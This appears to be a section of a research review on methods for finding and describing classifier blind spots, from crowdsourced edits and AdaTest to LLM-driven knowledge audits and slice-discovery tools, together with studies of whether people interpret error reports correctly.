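*Contradict the Machine* (Vandenhof and Law, 2019) starts from the same kind of pool as UUB, the 2017 bandit, but lets workers modify the inputs in it. The method first learns rules that separate the inputs the model confidently assigns to the critical class from all the others. Each rule lists words that must be present or absent. An adapted version of CART, a standard decision-tree algorithm, produces rules that are short enough to read and do not overlap, so no input falls under more than one. For a classifier of film reviews with "positive" as the critical class, one rule might be that a review containing "best" but not "bad" gets a confident "positive".

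A worker then receives a rule and a random input from the pool that the rule covers, and has three options:

- If the model's label is wrong, the worker reports the error.
- If the label is right, the worker edits the text so that its true label changes while the rule still holds.
- If no such edit seems possible, the worker rejects the task.

For example, a worker who receives "The best film I have seen this year" might change it to "The best thing about this film is that it ends". The new review is negative but still contains "best" and not "bad". Suppose that "best" adds 2 to the classifier's raw score and the other words add nothing. The classifier then gives the review a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻²) = 0.88 of being positive, so the worker has created an unknown unknown. If the worker had also called the film "dull", and that word subtracted 1.5, the probability would be only 0.62, below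 the 0.65 threshold used in the 2017 experiments. An edit can satisfy the rule without creating an unknown unknown because the rule only approximates the model.

Thompson sampling chooses the next rule. For each rule, it tracks how often the inputs are already errors, how often workers reject the task, and how often their edits fool the model. Suppose 10% of a rule's inputs are errors, workers reject 20% of the rest, and half of the edits fool the model. Before costs, each query then finds 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.46 errors on average, compared with 0.1 for a search that could only check labels.

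Vandenhof and Law tested the method with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and three sets of texts. To create blind spots, they clustered the training data and discarded one cluster. Its total utility was higher than UUB's by 67.5% for film reviews, 32.1% for food reviews and 68.5% for text messages that might be spam. These figures subtract a fixed cost for each of the three actions, so they depend on how much more an edit costs than a label. The extended abstract does not give the costs.

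Choosing rules at random did about as well as Thompson sampling, probably because editing makes the regions more alike and leaves a policy less to gain from choosing between them. In the example above, switching to a rule that covered twice as many existing errors, 20% instead of 10%, would raise the yield only from 0.46 to 0.52, because most finds come from the edits. The same switch would double the yield of a search that only checks labels. Thompson sampling therefore cannot explain much of the advantage over UUB, which must come from the workers' edits and the rules. Without rules, workers did far worse on two of the datasets. The exception was the film reviews, where only 60.7% of the texts that the rules covered received a confident "positive".

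An edited review starts as a real review, which keeps it close to the subject. But the reward pushes workers towards sarcasm and odd phrasing, and the result does not show how common these are in real reviews. The classifier was also easy to fool because it was a logistic regression that counted words and ignored their order. It could not distinguish praise for a film from relief that the film was over.

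### Searching a large photograph collection

Crowdsourcing Adverse Test Sets for Machine Learning (CATS4ML), a public contest that Google researchers launched in 2020, asked people to find real photographs that models get wrong. Aroyo and Paritosh contrast these with photographs to which a program has added noise that people hardly notice but a model is fooled by. Unaltered photographs are a better guide to everyday failures than the altered ones, which show what an attacker could do.

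The slides for CATS4ML (2021) describe a contest that gave participants 1.3 million photographs from the Open Images collection and 24 target labels, such as "bird", "muffin" and "nurse". Participants submitted photograph-label pairs that they thought a machine had judged wrongly. A pair scored points if human raters disagreed with the average score of several models, so the contest favored mistakes that many models share over mistakes peculiar to one.

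Parrish, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Is a picture of a bird a bird?*, analysed the results for 23 of the labels. Only ten people took part, but they submitted more than 14,000 pairs. Nineteen raters in the United States, India and Canada judged whether each label applied, and 14 raters later judged whether a machine's answer was correct for most of the pairs. The researchers counted an answer as clear if at least 66% of the raters agreed on it, and compared the clear answers with those of six Google image models:

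| Group | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All valid pairs, without duplicates | 10,668 | 100% |
| No clear answer from the raters | 4,104 | 38.5% of all pairs |
| Clear answer | 6,564 | 61.5% of all pairs |
| At least one of the six models wrong | 4,780 | 72.8% of clear pairs |
| All six models wrong | 710 | 10.8% of clear pairs |

The 72.8% excludes the unclear pairs. Of all submissions, 45% were clear mistakes by at least one model and 7% by all six. The contest did not compare submissions with random photographs, so it does not show how much the participants' searching helped. The counts also include every disagreement between a model and the raters, whether or not the model was confident.

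The raters' most common explanation for the 710 pairs that fooled every model was visual similarity, as when a bat looks like a bird. It applied to 55% of the pairs, while unusual depictions applied to 33% and misleading backgrounds to 30%.

The large unclear group is a warning for any search that rewards disagreement between a model and its oracle. People who look for strange examples will also find ones on which other people disagree, such as a painting of a bird, a team mascot or a roast chicken. More than half of the "bird" pairs had no clear answer. When the question asked raters to judge the machine's answer instead of the photograph, 36% of the pairs they saw changed category. Nearly all of these moved into or out of the unclear group, and only 15 of 8,326 changed from a clear yes to a clear no or the reverse. Although the photographs are real, people don't agree that the model is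 wrong about many of them. *Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification* (Paritosh, 2021) presents a benchmark built from the submissions.

### Tests that a language model proposes

Writing tests by hand is slow, and people soon run out of ideas. A language model can produce hundreds of tests in a short time, but it often gets the expected answer wrong. Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022), in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, combine the two in a tool called AdaTest. A test consists of an input and an expectation, for example that a sentiment classifier should not label "I am a racial minority" negative. The tool works in a loop:

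1. The tester opens a topic, such as statements about immigration, that contains a few tests.
2. The tool puts seven of these tests into a prompt for the language model GPT-3. Those that come closest to failing tend to go last, where they influence the output most.
3. GPT-3 writes between 25 and 150 new tests. The tool runs them on the audited model and sorts them by how badly the model does.
4. The tester looks at the top few, keeps the valid ones and sorts them into subtopics. The tests that the tester keeps can go into the next prompt.

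Each round therefore starts near the worst failures of the previous one. In one session, the classifier gave "This is not good" a 0 probability of being positive. The next suggestions scored 0.28 and 0.6, and then "I didn't think the eggs were very good" scored 0.94.

Ten people with a background in machine learning used AdaTest and CheckList, an earlier tool that generates tests from templates, to look for failures in a commercial sentiment classifier and in GPT-2, an older language model. They had eight minutes per task. They found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList, after the researchers removed invalid tests and near-duplicates. They found fewer failures with AdaTest in only one of 80 combinations of person and task, and the difference was a single test.

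In a second study, 24 Americans without technical training looked for harmless political statements that a moderation system labelled toxic. Half called themselves progressive and half conservative. They spent five minutes writing their own statements, with the system's label updating at every keystroke, and then ten minutes using AdaTest. Their rate of finding failures rose tenfold. Because AdaTest always came second, practice may explain part of this, but Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that it accounts for a factor of 2.5 at most, which still leaves a fourfold improvement.

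This study also checked whether the statements were realistic. Participants were told to write only what they would feel comfortable posting or, when writing for the opposing side, what its supporters would post. Additional raters then judged whether they could imagine posting the statements that represented their own views. They said they could about twice as often when the writer shared those views as when the writer was pretending to. A tester can therefore create convincing failures that the people concerned would rarely encounter. The remedy is to recruit testers from that group.

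One case study gives stronger evidence that created tests matter in practice. A software team had already used CheckList and its own GPT-3 examples to improve a model that detects tasks in emails and meeting notes. One member then spent about three hours with AdaTest, repeatedly finding failures and retraining the model on them. The researchers labelled two new datasets from sources that the team had not used for training. The retrained model's F1 scores on them were 77.3 and 76.5, compared with 65.6 and 66.0 for the version trained on the team's own examples. If the created tests had little to do with real emails and notes, training on them should not have helped this much.

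Repeated testing mattered because a repair often causes new errors. After training on neutral statements about immigration, one classifier also labelled "I oppose the Muslim ban" neutral. Testers found this mistake in the next round and corrected it in the round after that. *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023) extends the tool with prompt templates based on the strategies of expert auditors, which let testers steer the suggestions more directly.

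### Retrieving photographs near earlier failures

*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) introduces AdaVision, which applies the same idea to photographs but retrieves existing ones instead of generating them. The photographs come from LAION-5B, a collection of five billion images from the web. The tester types a topic, such as "stop sign", and CLIP finds matching photographs. The tester then marks some of the model's answers as passed or failed, and marks a photograph as off-topic if it does not match the topic or would not be realistic in the intended application. The off-topic label lets the tester directly exclude inputs that the model will never receive.

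For the next round, the tool combines the embeddings of up to three photographs, preferably failures, into one embedding f. It then blends f with the embedding t of the topic's name:

query = (sin((1 − λ)α) × f + sin(λα) × t) / sin α.

Here α is the angle between f and t, and λ is a random number between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 the search matches photographs only to the failures, and at λ = 1 only to the topic's name. If the angle is 90° and λ is 1/3, the failures get a weight of 0.87 and the name a weight of 0.5. A small classifier learns from the tester's marks and moves likely failures to the top of the list. GPT-3 suggests new topics based on those with high failure rates.

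In a study with 40 people, testers found close to twice as many failures with the full tool as with a simpler version that searched only by the topic's name. Twelve people found at least two distinct problems with the full tool, compared with one using the simpler version. The simpler version also lacked the topic suggestions and automatic sorting, so the study does not isolate the effect of searching near failures. A separate test on 12 topics isolated that effect and found that, once the first few failures had turned up, searching near failures found more errors in 100 retrieved photographs than searching by name.

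Gao and colleagues also compared the topics that testers found with the groups that Domino, the slice discovery method, found in a labelled test set. They collected new photographs for each description and measured how often two image models failed on them:

| Source of the description | Failure rate, ViT-H/14 | Failure rate, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the object only | 1.3% | 15.7% |
| Domino, captions from templates | 8.6% | 20.4% |
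| Domino, captions from an image model | 7.3% | 25.5% |
| AdaVision | 28.5% | 56.9% |

These figures exclude the 62% of template captions and 33% of the others that made no sense or did not mention the right object. Domino had a harder task, however, because it had to infer what the errors had in common from the test set photographs alone. AdaVision's testers could try out a guess on new photographs, refine it and then submit their five topics with the most failures. One Domino caption, for instance, described a woman sitting on a chair holding a broom. The caption makes sense, but ViT-H/14 failed on only 10% of new photographs that matched it, so the chair and the woman probably had not caused the errors in the test set.

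The failure rates could be inflated because the photographs that CLIP ranks highest for a phrase are not a random sample of those that fit it. A check on a second source suggests that they were not inflated by much. Before any repair, ViT-H/14 was wrong on 27% of the LAION-5B photographs for the AdaVision topics and 23% of those from a Google image search. After training on 600 of the testers' photographs, it was wrong on about 9% from either source, and its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs did not change.

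A topic's failure rate does not measure how common the topic is. Testers found that ViT-H/14 labels a witch on a broom "cauldron", which shows that the model relies on the hat, but few applications will receive many images of witches. A car, however, could well encounter stop signs partly covered in snow, which Google's object detector missed.

### Language models in place of human writers

AdaTest and AdaVision leave the judgement to a person. In *Illuminating Blind Spots*, Lippmann, Spaan and Yang (2024) asked whether a language model could do the whole job of the crowd workers, from explaining an error to writing new examples. They used two programs to create confident errors in three text classifiers, one by replacing words with synonyms and the other by changing individual characters. A person or GPT-3.5 then saw an original text with its altered version and wrote a hypothesis about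 the cause of the error, such as a weakness with uncommon words. In half of the cases, they also wrote a second hypothesis about a different weakness. They then wrote a new example to fit each hypothesis, and the researchers retrained the classifier on these examples, which enlarged the training set by 2%.

The work of 168 people cost $1,072, while GPT-3.5 produced the same number of examples for $46. The table shows how many confident errors the two programs could cause before and after retraining:

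| Task | Alteration | Before | GPT-3.5's examples | People's examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do two sentences mean the same? | synonyms | 952 | 851 | 418 |
| | characters | 936 | 882 | 802 |
| Is a film review positive? | synonyms | 1,882 | 1,241 | 1,518 |
| | characters | 1,682 | 1,448 | 1,412 |
| Does a sentence answer a question? | synonyms | 1,923 | 1,536 | 2,028 |
| | characters | 2,597 | 1,746 | 2,325 |

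Lippmann and colleagues report average reductions of 19.5% for GPT-3.5 and 16.8% for people, and conclude that language models are better at this. The counts in the table support the first figure but give 18.5% for people, which narrows the gap from 2.7 percentage points to 1. GPT-3.5 and people each did better in three of the six rows. People did much better on one task but made matters slightly worse on another, so GPT-3.5 was more consistent. It also cost about a twenty-third as much. The comparison may understate the difference between people and machines, because some workers' answers looked as if ChatGPT had written them.

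The experiment measures repair rather than discovery, and it did not include a classifier retrained on ordinary extra examples, so some of the improvement might come from having more data of any kind. The errors are also artificial. Customers make spelling mistakes, but they do not choose synonyms to change a classifier's prediction. Some replacements also alter the meaning. In one review, "haphazard" became "thoughtless", and another program changed the date "June 15" to "John 15", which one worker recognised as a Bible verse but GPT-3.5 did not.

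### Searching an encyclopedia for a model's gaps

Since then, language models have come to write most tests of this kind, and often the audited model is a language model too. Its possible inputs include any question, so no fixed pool can represent them all. Song, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base*, search Wikipedia instead, with 28.8 million paragraphs from 7.1 million pages. Their method, stochastic error ascent, moves towards material similar to what the model has already got wrong:

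1. Draw 40 random paragraphs from 13 broad subject categories.
2. Have GPT-4o write 25 multiple-choice questions about each paragraph, and put them to the audited model.
3. Mark a paragraph as a source if the model gets more than half of its questions wrong.
4. Use embeddings to find pages with summaries similar to the sources, then the most similar paragraphs on those pages. Choose 40 of these at random as the next batch.
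5. Link each source to the similar error-prone paragraphs that follow from it, and drop sources that lead to few errors.
6. Repeat from the second step until the budget runs out.

The method averages the error rates of all the paragraphs that descend from a source, and drops the source if the average is below 0.5. If a source led to three paragraphs with error rates of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the average would be 0.4, so the search would stop looking near that source even though the model had failed on the source itself.

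Twenty rounds use 20,000 questions on 800 paragraphs, or one paragraph in 36,000. Writing the questions cost about $30 per audited model, and the answers cost from 35 cents for GPT-4o mini to $48 for DeepSeek-R1, which writes out long reasoning before answering.

Song and colleagues compared stochastic error ascent with two other methods on eight models from 2024 and early 2025. The first, AutoBencher, also retrieves Wikipedia pages to build difficult tests. With the same number of questions, the models got 38% of the questions from stochastic error ascent wrong on average, compared with 30% of AutoBencher's. The second, Automated Capability Discovery, has a language model invent tasks from its own knowledge. Stochastic error ascent found 40.7 times as many errors as this method for the same budget, but the two counts are not directly comparable because one is of error-prone paragraphs and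 the other is of failed tasks.

The researchers compared guided search with random selection of paragraphs on four models. The models' error rate rose from round to round under guided search but barely changed under random selection. Knowledge errors therefore cluster by subject, at least enough for similarity to guide a search. The paper shows this result only as curves, so the exact size of the gain is hard to state.

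Five students checked 1,000 of the questions and found that every answer was correct and appeared in the paragraph. But the audited model is not given the paragraph. A question such as "In which year did the band release its second album?" would pass this check, although nobody could answer it without knowing which band it refers to. Some of the counted errors may come from such questions.

The stated objective is to find the set of paragraphs with the highest average error rate that the budget allows. One weakness is that a single paragraph on which the model gets everything wrong would satisfy it perfectly. The algorithm avoids this by continuing until the money runs out, but it doesn't reward variety. After the first random batch, it searches only near known failures, much like the greedy bandit policy. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the starting paragraphs affect what it finds.

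How much these gaps matter depends on who uses the model. Most of Wikipedia covers subjects that few people ask about, and the search selects the pages where the model does worst, which may well be the most obscure ones. It also counts every wrong answer, even those the model would have given with little confidence. A company that uses a language model to answer questions about its products would learn more by running the same search over its own manuals.

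### Looking for new kinds of failure

*ProbeLLM*, from 2026, adds the exploration that stochastic error ascent lacks. Its search has two modes. In the broad mode, the program groups the earlier questions by similarity, shows a language model one example from each group and prompts it to write a question on a different topic. In the narrow mode, the program tests whether a failure recurs by having the language model change names or details in the question. The search uses an upper-confidence rule like UCB's to choose the mode and the earlier question to build on.

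The search's stated utility is the sum of min(nₖ, m) over all kinds of failure, where nₖ is the number of failures found of kind k and m is a cap. With a cap of 5, 20 failures of one kind add 5 to the sum, while five failures of each of four kinds add 20. But the search's upper-confidence rule scores each question by how often its follow-ups fail, so the search doesn't directly optimise this sum, and variety depends on using the broad mode enough. When the search audited Grok 4.1 Fast, the broad mode produced 34% of the tests that started from one benchmark and 69% of those from another.

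The program writes only questions with checkable answers, and it can search the web and run code to verify the answers. Starting from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, it found failure rates of 38% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 47% for Grok 4.1 Fast and 65% for GPT-4o mini. These figures cannot be used to rank the models, because the search adapts to each one, so they face different questions.

*Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models* (2026) uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, to generate questions that a model answers confidently and correctly as well as questions it cannot answer. The questions it answers correctly help show where a gap ends, which Bansal and Weld's coverage utility did not reward.

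Users can partly control how realistic the test inputs are by choosing the starting questions. *ProbeLLM* can start from any prompts a user supplies, so a company could use requests its customers have sent. The narrow mode would then stay close to real use, while the broad mode would, by design, move away from it. The company would still have to compare each new kind of failure with its customers' requests to find out how often it occurs.

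## How are blind spots reported, and do people read the reports correctly?

A search for blind spots produces a set of inputs, but an engineer needs a statement, such as "this model mistakes white dogs for cats". Someone has to infer that statement from the inputs, and they can infer the wrong one even when the search has worked.

### Patterns, pictures and captions

In Lakkaraju and colleagues' method, each DSP region comes with the pattern that defines it, so the search also produces a description. For the photographs, they printed the super-pixels of the white-chihuahua, white-cat and brown-dog regions next to a chart of the queries UUB spent on each. They named these regions from their own reading of the super-pixels and did not test whether other people would read them the same way. The number of queries is a poor guide to how serious a problem is. A region of 20 photographs can receive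 only 20 queries, even if the model gets every one wrong, while a region of 1,000 with an error rate of 30% might receive 200. Readers would learn more from the number of errors found, the number of checks made and the size of the region.

Domino, Spotlight and similar methods group images by their embeddings, so they produce no pattern to report. They usually show a grid of a slice's most typical images, and the reader decides what the images have in common.

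Barlow, the decision-tree method from Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, adds heat maps that show which part of an image a feature responds to, and gives an error rate for each group. In one example, a network's measured failure rate was 31% for all purses but 42% for those with a low value for one feature, and these contained 64% of the failures. The heat maps for this feature highlighted buckles, which the authors interpreted to mean that the network has more trouble with purses that have no buckle.

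Machine-written captions save readers from naming a group themselves, although many of Domino's captions made no sense. *VibE* (Yuan, Walker and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer tool from Apple that also suggests causes. The tool shows GPT-4 the captions of a group's ten worst and ten best images and asks it for ten concepts that fit the worst images better. It then ranks the concepts by the probability that a random bad image matches the concept more closely than a random good one.

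Twenty images are too few to rank the concepts reliably. Even if the ten concepts were unrelated to the errors and to each other, the best of them would score about 0.70 on average, where 0.5 is chance. VibE therefore also lets engineers search the whole dataset for a concept and compare the model's performance on the matching images and on the rest.

### What a model should know

A list of concepts can also describe an error. In *What Should You Know?*, Sharifi Noorian, Qiu and colleagues (2022) present Scalpel-HS, which compares what a model has learned with what it should have learned. In one example, a model labels a kitchen "conference room" because it relies on a chair and the ceiling. In their view, this explains only part of the mistake, because the model also did not use the oven, microwave, counter and sink, which a person would use to recognise a kitchen.

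The method works as follows:

1. A program lists the objects in each photograph and the relations between them. It also produces a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most affected the model's prediction.
2. The program divides the photographs into groups by appearance and content, and picks one representative of each.
3. Workers correct the list of objects for each representative and choose the smallest set that identifies the scene. This is what the model should know.
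4. Other workers name the objects that the saliency map highlights. This is what the model "really knows".
5. The program compares the two answers and flags other confident predictions in the same group as likely errors.

The report is a set of triples. For example, ⟨kitchen, −oven, conference room⟩ means that the model mistook a kitchen for a conference room because it missed the oven, and ⟨conference room, +sofa, living room⟩ means that it mistook a conference room for a living room because of a sofa. The notation is easy to misread. The companion page for *What Should You Know?* labels two examples with a plus sign "false negative", but they are false positives by the paper's definition.

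To test the method, Sharifi Noorian and colleagues planted nine biases in the training data. They removed ovens from the kitchens, for instance, and beds from every type of room except bedrooms. The table compares Scalpel-HS with UUB by F1 score on photographs from two collections:

| Planted bias | Network | UUB, Places | Scalpel-HS, Places | UUB, MIT67 | Scalpel-HS, MIT67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
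| Misleading concept | ResNet | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Misleading concept | DenseNet | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Missed concept | ResNet | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Missed concept | DenseNet | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.48 |

The average gain over UUB is 31%, but individual gains range from under 3% to 64%. The authors' statement that Scalpel-HS did best in every setting and on every measure is not quite true. With ResNet and missed concepts, UUB had higher recall on Places (63% against 53%), and a simple outlier rule had slightly higher precision on MIT67.

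The two methods also require different amounts of human work. UUB needs one label per photograph, while the pay rates for Scalpel-HS imply that workers spent nearly seven minutes on a task. But Scalpel-HS can flag many photographs that nobody has looked at. On Places, people annotated 300 photographs, about a fifth as many as there were planted errors, and the method detected over 60% of those errors.

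The method's explanations were less reliable than its detection of errors. For ResNet, the F1 score for naming the planted cause was 0.73 on Places and 0.49 on MIT67 when the cause was a misleading concept, and about 0.55 on both when it was a missed one. The score was perfect for living rooms without a sofa on Places, but only 0.13 and 0.08 for conference rooms without a "woman at table". Asking people what the model should know raised precision and recall by only 5% compared with asking only what it had learned. Asking what it should know may improve readers' understanding more than it improves detection, but the explanations were compared with the planted causes, not with what readers understood from them.

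Blind spots can also be reported using a fixed list of reasons. In *Perspective*, Sharifi Noorian, Qiu and colleagues (2023) had people annotate 10,000 photographs for anything unusual, and developed 20 codes covering content, visibility, image quality and composition. Unusual content was the largest category. The codes are easy to count and compare, but they describe the photographs, so someone still has to check whether a particular model fails on those photographs.

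### Testing readers' conclusions

Developers of slice discovery methods have often written their own descriptions of the slices and taken a clear description as a sign of success. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, instead tested whether other people's descriptions were true.

The researchers trained a network to detect objects in photographs from COCO and did not plant any errors. They chose five objects: aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For every object, Domino and PlaneSpot each produced four slices, and the researchers made four more from random errors as a baseline, for a total of 60 slices.

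Fifteen participants each saw 12 slices, four from each source, without knowing which source a slice came from. Each slice went to three participants and appeared as a grid of 20 photographs, with red borders around the ones in which the network had missed the object. Participants described one group on which they thought the network did worse, marked the photographs that fitted their description, and rated how hard the slice was to describe.

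This produced 180 hypotheses. To check each hypothesis, the researchers used CLIP to rank photographs of the object by how well they matched the description, looked through the top 80 and kept up to 40 that fitted. They found at least 15 fitting photographs for 136 hypotheses and left out the other 44. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the network's accuracy on the fitting photographs was at least 20 percentage points lower than on 100 photographs that CLIP retrieved using only the object's name.

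| Source of the slices | Correct hypotheses | Photographs that fitted, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |

Only Domino's lead over random errors was statistically significant. About half of all the hypotheses were correct. People can guess at common difficulties, such as small or partly hidden objects, from almost any collection of mistakes, which helps explain the 35% for random errors.

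The researchers left out some hypotheses, which could affect the comparison. The published percentages and standard errors imply that they checked 44 of 60 hypotheses for Domino, 41 of 60 for PlaneSpot and 51 of 60 for random errors. If all the unchecked ones were wrong, the shares of correct hypotheses would be 53%, 33% and 30%. Domino would still have a clear lead, but PlaneSpot would hardly differ from random errors. The results are also less certain than they would be with 136 independent hypotheses, because three people described each slice and there were only 20 slices per source.

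The percentages depend on how the researchers retrieved the photographs. CLIP tends to retrieve clear views, so the network detected broccoli in 88% of the 100 photographs used for comparison but in only 58% of all broccoli photographs. A group with 65% accuracy would therefore count as a blind spot even though the network does better on it than on broccoli in general. Johnson and colleagues made the comparison this way because the photographs retrieved for a hypothesis are probably easier than average too. When they compared with all photographs of the object instead, fewer hypotheses counted as correct, but their main findings did not change.

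### Clear slices and disagreeing readers

Participants found the slices from Domino and PlaneSpot easier to describe than random errors, and their descriptions matched more of the photographs. But hypotheses that matched more photographs were no more likely to be correct. The correlation between the number of matching photographs and correctness was only 0.06. Among hypotheses that matched at least 15 of the 20 photographs, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses from these two methods.

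Readers also disagreed about what they saw. All three gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the 40 slices from Domino and PlaneSpot, including one that showed broccoli on pizza. For 30% of the slices, all three descriptions were different. Johnson and colleagues think disagreement could be useful if a team treats each description as a candidate and tests it.

The participants were computer science students who had taken a graduate course in machine learning or a related field, or had practical experience. They looked at objects that were easy to recognise. Doctors reading scans or moderators reading comments know their material much better, so they might describe slices differently.

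### Why a group of errors misleads

Plumb and colleagues' example of zebras with people shows how a clear description can lead to a false conclusion. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 photographs of zebras, 200 of them with people, and a model is 90% accurate whether or not people are present. It makes 20 errors on zebras with people and 80 on the rest. If a method returns only those 20 errors as a slice, the model appears to be very bad at zebras with people, although it does no worse on them than on other zebras.

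The grid shows what the errors have in common, but the reader wants to know how often photographs of that kind are errors. Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(error | people) = P(people | error) × P(error) / P(people).

In the example, people appear in 20% of the errors and in 20% of all the photographs, so the error rate for zebras with people is 0.2 × 0.1 / 0.2 = 10%, the same as the overall rate. If people appeared in 60% of the errors instead, the error rate for zebras with people would be 30%. A property therefore points to a blind spot only if it is more common among the errors than among all the inputs, and readers cannot make that comparison from a grid of errors alone.

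Domino and PlaneSpot look for groups with many errors, so the photographs they pick can make a group look worse than it is, even though the slices in the study by Johnson and colleagues included some correct predictions. Johnson and colleagues suggest that this is why clear slices were no more reliable than unclear ones. Newer methods still aim for clarity. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines the task as finding high-error slices that are as coherent as possible, so that they are easy to interpret. A coherent slice is easier to describe, but the description still needs to be tested.

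### Checking a description on fresh inputs

The remedy is to write the description first and then collect new inputs that fit it, without looking at the model's answers. The sample should exclude the inputs that suggested the description and include successes as well as failures. In the zebra example, the model would make about four errors on 40 new photographs of zebras with people and about four on 40 of zebras without people, so there would be no evidence of a blind spot.

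The sample has to be large enough that testers rarely report a blind spot because of chance. Suppose a model is 90% accurate overall and 80% accurate on some group, and a tester reports a blind spot only if the measured gap exceeds 20 points. With 15 photographs, the minimum in the study by Johnson and colleagues, the tester would wrongly report this group about 16% of the time. With 40 photographs, that falls to about 4%.

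The measured accuracy also depends on how the sample is collected. In a small experiment with five descriptions, Johnson and colleagues changed how CLIP ranked the photographs, and the network's accuracy on the retrieved ones fell from 65% to 35%. The gap was narrower among photographs that actually matched the descriptions. Some descriptions are also too vague to test. Two people collecting photographs of stop signs "far away from the camera" may disagree about which ones qualify.

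Some methods avoid the zebra problem from the start. UUB draws inputs at random within each region, so it finds correct predictions as well as errors. Zhang and colleagues also use both correct predictions and errors when they test whether errors become more common as a phrase fits better.

A fresh sample can show that a model does worse on a group, but not why. *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports* (Cabrera, Druck and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model that detects glasses and fails on people with clear frames. The cause might instead be that these people wear their glasses low on the nose. Researchers can test this by darkening the frames in a photograph and running the model again. If the prediction doesn't change, the clear frames were probably not the cause.

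### What practitioners do

Cabrera and colleagues also had crowd workers write short explanations of why a model had failed on a photograph. A tool called Deblinder arranged the words from these explanations on a map. Ten practitioners, eight of them doctoral candidates, used it to study a glasses detector that was over 99% accurate. Seven suspected that thin, clear or rimless frames caused errors, five suspected dark lenses, and four suspected covered eyes. They agreed more than the readers of slices did, perhaps because the explanations were already in words. One of the ten did not realise at first that all the photographs were errors, the same misunderstanding that makes the zebra slice so misleading.

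Singla and colleagues showed Barlow's reports to 14 practitioners at Microsoft. Each looked at two groups of images, the first of which the researchers had chosen because it was easy to describe. Ten people could describe both groups, and the other four could describe one. Some found a feature hard to describe because it mixed two concepts, such as sky and wires. Participants noticed several suspicious shortcuts, including a feature for seat belts that seemed to detect hair. But Johnson and colleagues point out that the study did not check whether participants' claims about the model were true.

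Engineers often skip that check in their own work. Yuan and colleagues interviewed seven engineers who work on computer vision at a technology company, and found that they seldom tested their explanations before changing the model, the data or the performance measure. They lacked suitable tools. One engineer spent one to two hours picking out images by hand. Another found that a food detector did badly on burgers photographed with other dishes, but couldn't tell whether the fries, the bread, both or neither caused the problem.

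Later evaluations have not always measured correctness either. Chen and colleagues asked four practitioners to compare HiBug2 with its predecessor, and all four preferred HiBug2 on every criterion. This is evidence that practitioners prefer using HiBug2, but not that it leads them to better conclusions. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) relies on the assumption that a fluent but wrong machine-written explanation misleads its reader. The paper acknowledges that it did not test this assumption, but research on automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's advice without looking for contrary evidence, makes it plausible.

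### Teaching users where a model fails

Some reports are for the people who use a model rather than those who build it. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) taught 20 people where GPT-3.5 Turbo tends to succeed and fail on exam questions. An earlier study had found that such teaching did not help people answer questions more accurately with the model's help. But someone can correctly decide not to trust the model and still not know the answer, so Stringham and colleagues measured how well people could predict the model's failures.

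Eighteen of the 20 improved, and the average improvement was large and statistically significant. It varied widely by subject, however:

| Subject | Accuracy before teaching | Accuracy after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| Anatomy | 50% | 40% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

Where people got worse, they seem to have applied descriptions to questions that didn't clearly fit them. So even a true description can mislead someone who applies it too widely. The study had no comparison group, and participants answered the same questions before and after the lesson, so some of the improvement may come from thinking about them twice. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends, because a pilot with online workers had produced too many unusable answers.

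Stringham and colleagues also tested whether programs can write the descriptions. They took the topics on which a language model was wrong at least a third of the time and scored how closely each method's descriptions matched them, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match). The simplest method, which gave GPT-4o all the wrong answers and prompted it to describe what they shared, scored between 2.9 and 4.5. A method that grouped questions by their embeddings never scored above 3.25.

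The simple method's success does not contradict the zebra example, even though the method was given only errors. The score uses only the best match for each known topic, so false descriptions do not lower it. On the mathematics exam questions, the model did badly enough in all five subjects for each to count as a failure pattern, so even a plain list of subjects would have scored well.

### Responses to a finding

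A wrong conclusion can be expensive. Johnson and colleagues imagine a company that believes its self-driving cars miss stop signs in snow. The company might send crews to snowy regions to collect more data, or delay the launch there. If the detector works just as well in snow, the data collection or delay is unnecessary, and retraining could make the detector worse elsewhere.

If the finding is correct, the quickest response is to switch the model off in the affected region, as Lakkaraju and colleagues suggest. A DSP pattern makes this easy because a program can check whether a new input meets its conditions. A caption such as "white dogs" is harder to use because someone would first need a reliable way to recognise white dogs. Siegl and colleagues describe the reverse approach of using the model only for groups on which it does well.

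Switching a model off in a region also discards its correct answers there. If the error rate in the region is 80%, this discards one correct answer for every four errors avoided. At 30%, it discards seven correct answers for every three errors avoided. Inputs from the region can go to a person instead, as Sharifi Noorian and colleagues suggest in *Perspective*, if there are enough people to handle them.

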